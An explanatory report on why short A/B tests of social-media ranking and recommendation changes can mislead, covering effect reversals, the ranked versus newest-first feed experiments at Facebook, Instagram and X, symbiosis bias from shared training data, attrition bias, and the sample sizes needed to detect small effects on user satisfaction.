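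YouTube nearly mistook a long-term gain in watch time for a loss when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. When Facebook cut its notifications to the relevant ones, time spent also fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

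A test by the search engine Bing suggests why activity can rise when a product gets worse. Bing deliberately showed some people poorer results. They put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Most participants in the 2026 workshop nevertheless considered such reversals rare, and thought published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. Netflix compared the results of 200 tests at two weeks and at two months and found that the launch decision would have been the same in 95% of them. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

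This is good evidence about ordinary product changes, but a two-month check could not have caught a loss that Facebook reported after two years. The participants thought reversals were more common in only three areas: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Reversals therefore seem to be concentrated among the changes that matter most for proxy divergence.

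Over time, the size of an effect changes far more often than its direction. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, the effect reaches 28% of its final size by day 14 and 88% after three months. In a test of how many advertisements the music service Pandora should play, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. A platform that weighs an immediate loss of clicks against a slow gain in daily users can easily make the wrong choice if it has only two weeks of data.

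*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting a new test's later results from its early results and a large store of completed tests. The prediction depends on the new change resembling the old ones. If early gains lasted in most of the stored tests, the store will provide little warning if a quality filter's early results don't last. Sigerson and colleagues add that few platforms have a large and representative collection of long tests. They also found that the short-run effect on the metric of interest is often hard to beat as a predictor.

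### Ranked feeds and newest-first feeds

Some of the longest-running public comparisons test the effect of ranking itself. Several platforms have kept groups of users on a feed that shows the newest posts first, often with some quality filters and rules for variety. Twitter kept 1% of its users on such a feed starting in 2016, when it introduced ranking.

| Test | Length | Effect of the newest-first feed |
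|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent −3%, still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −10% |
| Twitter, group kept since 2016 | Years | Posts seen per day about −38% |

Cunningham estimates that ranked feeds usually have a long-term advantage of 1% to 9% in daily users. These results are evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement raises activity now only by reducing it later, but they don't measure how glad people were of the extra time.

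The tests of 2020 belonged to a study of the US election by academics and Meta. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), by the Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the changes in what people saw:

| Content in the newest-first feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
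| Uncivil posts | −43% | No decrease |

The comparison can't show whether untrustworthy posts rose because of the loss of engagement ranking or the loss of Facebook's penalties for low-quality content, since the standard feed included both. Facebook had also taken temporary emergency measures against election misinformation during the study, so its standard feed probably contained less misinformation than usual.

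After three months, the newest-first feed had not significantly changed polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that, in a related experiment from the same period, cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% similarly had no measurable effect on many outcomes. The average user saw little of this material to begin with, and a small minority saw most of it, so the result is more informative about the average user than about that minority.

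A newer experiment suggests that switching ranking off is a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users to keep to either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

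Ranking led people to follow more conservative activists, which helps explain the difference because those activists' posts would also appear in a newest-first feed. After the experiment, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched. Still, the quarter of participants who began on the newest-first feed had mostly chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey did not record.

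Working without X made the researchers independent, but their sample was smaller and they had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed. The 2020 team had far better data. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, though it released platform-wide data only in aggregated form. Neither arrangement gave outsiders access to a company's existing holdout groups. The public learned about Facebook's group with fewer quality filters from leaked documents and a journalist's book.

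### Harm that reaches both groups

Like an ordinary test, a holdout comparison misses changes in what creators produce, because the same creators supply both groups. The Facebook users with fewer quality filters, for example, saw posts from publishers who still faced those filters with all other users. If Facebook had removed the filters for everyone, clickbait would have earned publishers more, and they would probably have made more of it. The two-year loss therefore likely understates the harm of removing the filters entirely. Milli and colleagues make the same objection to the 2020 election study, which could not measure how ranking affects what people post.

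The groups also share data. A platform wants to compare giving a new algorithm to everyone with giving it to no one, but in an ordinary test both algorithms train on the pooled logs. If the new version favours long videos, its users' views of them enter the pool, and the old version learns from those views too. When the test group is small, the new version learns almost entirely from data on the old one's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

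Suppose a platform tests whether to stop showing exploratory videos. These videos reduce watch time by 0.4% among the people who see them, but the data they supply raise everyone's watch time by 1%. In a small test, people without exploratory videos still benefit from other users' data, so they watch 0.4% more. When the platform removes the videos for everyone, it loses those data, and watch time falls to 0.6% below its original level.

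A holdout group might not expose this mistake. If 1% of users kept their exploratory videos but got recommendations from the shared models, those videos would still reduce their watch time by 0.4%, and they would lose nearly all of the 1% benefit. For years they would watch 0.4% less than everyone else, so the launch would look like a success.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of symbiosis bias in a large recommender that gave recent content more exposure in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the change, engagement with the boosted content was higher where users' earlier viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had the change. Shared training data would produce this pattern, though links that people sent across borders could explain part of it.

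| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each model trains only on its own group's responses | Less data, which can hurt one model more than the other |
| Separate data and items | Each group also has its own part of the catalogue | Fewer items to choose from |
| Clusters | Similar users go into the same group | Some data still passes between clusters |
| Weighted training | Each model gives less weight to examples it would rarely have produced | The platform must estimate those probabilities |

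If the two groups' data are kept separate, a platform can make the groups equally large and exclude everyone else, so that neither model starts with more data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes the weighted version, in which an extra model estimates how likely each logged example is to have come from either group. This method resembles off-policy correction. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that full separation removes the bias but is often infeasible.

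Tests also affect later tests. Once a platform launches a new ranker, that ranker's logs train whatever the platform tests next, so a change that was harmless under last year's system may be harmful under this year's. During a long test, the change being tested also shifts, because engineers keep adjusting it and the model keeps retraining. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

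Finally, people leaving the platform can distort the comparison. Suppose two groups each have 900 people who watch for 30 minutes a day and 100 who watch for five. If the 100 light users in one group quit, the average among its remaining users rises 9%, from 27.5 to 30 minutes, even though the group's total viewing falls by 1.8%. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this by counting people who don't appear as zero. This works for minutes and clicks but not for satisfaction, because people who have deleted the app won't answer the survey.

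### How many people a test needs

A platform could judge its launches by satisfaction or well-being instead of activity, but the effects are usually too small to detect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

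| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 |

Detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 39,000 respondents in each group. If one person in 50 answers, the platform has to ask nearly two million people per group. With baseline data, the required number of respondents is multiplied by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.7, the platform needs about 20,000 respondents per group, but it has to survey the same people twice.

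If one in five users gives the top satisfaction rating, a test would need about 2.5 million answers per group to reliably detect a rise of 0.5%. That was the gain from Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful" interactions. Measures of sentiment are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions", according to an internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

In the X experiment, about 600 people in each group had started on the newest-first feed. By the same formula, that is enough to detect an effect of 0.16 standard deviations without baseline data. The reported shift of 0.12 was estimated using baseline data and has a 95% range from 0.04 to 0.21, so some shift is likely but its size is uncertain.

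A small average effect can hide a larger effect on a few people. If a change lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for one user in ten, the average falls by only 0.02. A platform would need to survey about 39,000 people per group to detect that drop among all users, but fewer than 400 per group if it could identify the affected users and survey only them. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such differences are. Several platforms reported seeing them frequently, while others found that most ranking changes had much the same proportional effect on everyone.

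Holdout groups make small effects easier to find by letting them accumulate. If a launch lowers satisfaction by 0.005 standard deviations, a platform will almost certainly miss the effect in a two-week test. If the effects of 20 such launches add up, a group that received none of them would differ from other users by 0.1 standard deviations, which the platform could detect with 1,570 survey answers from each group.
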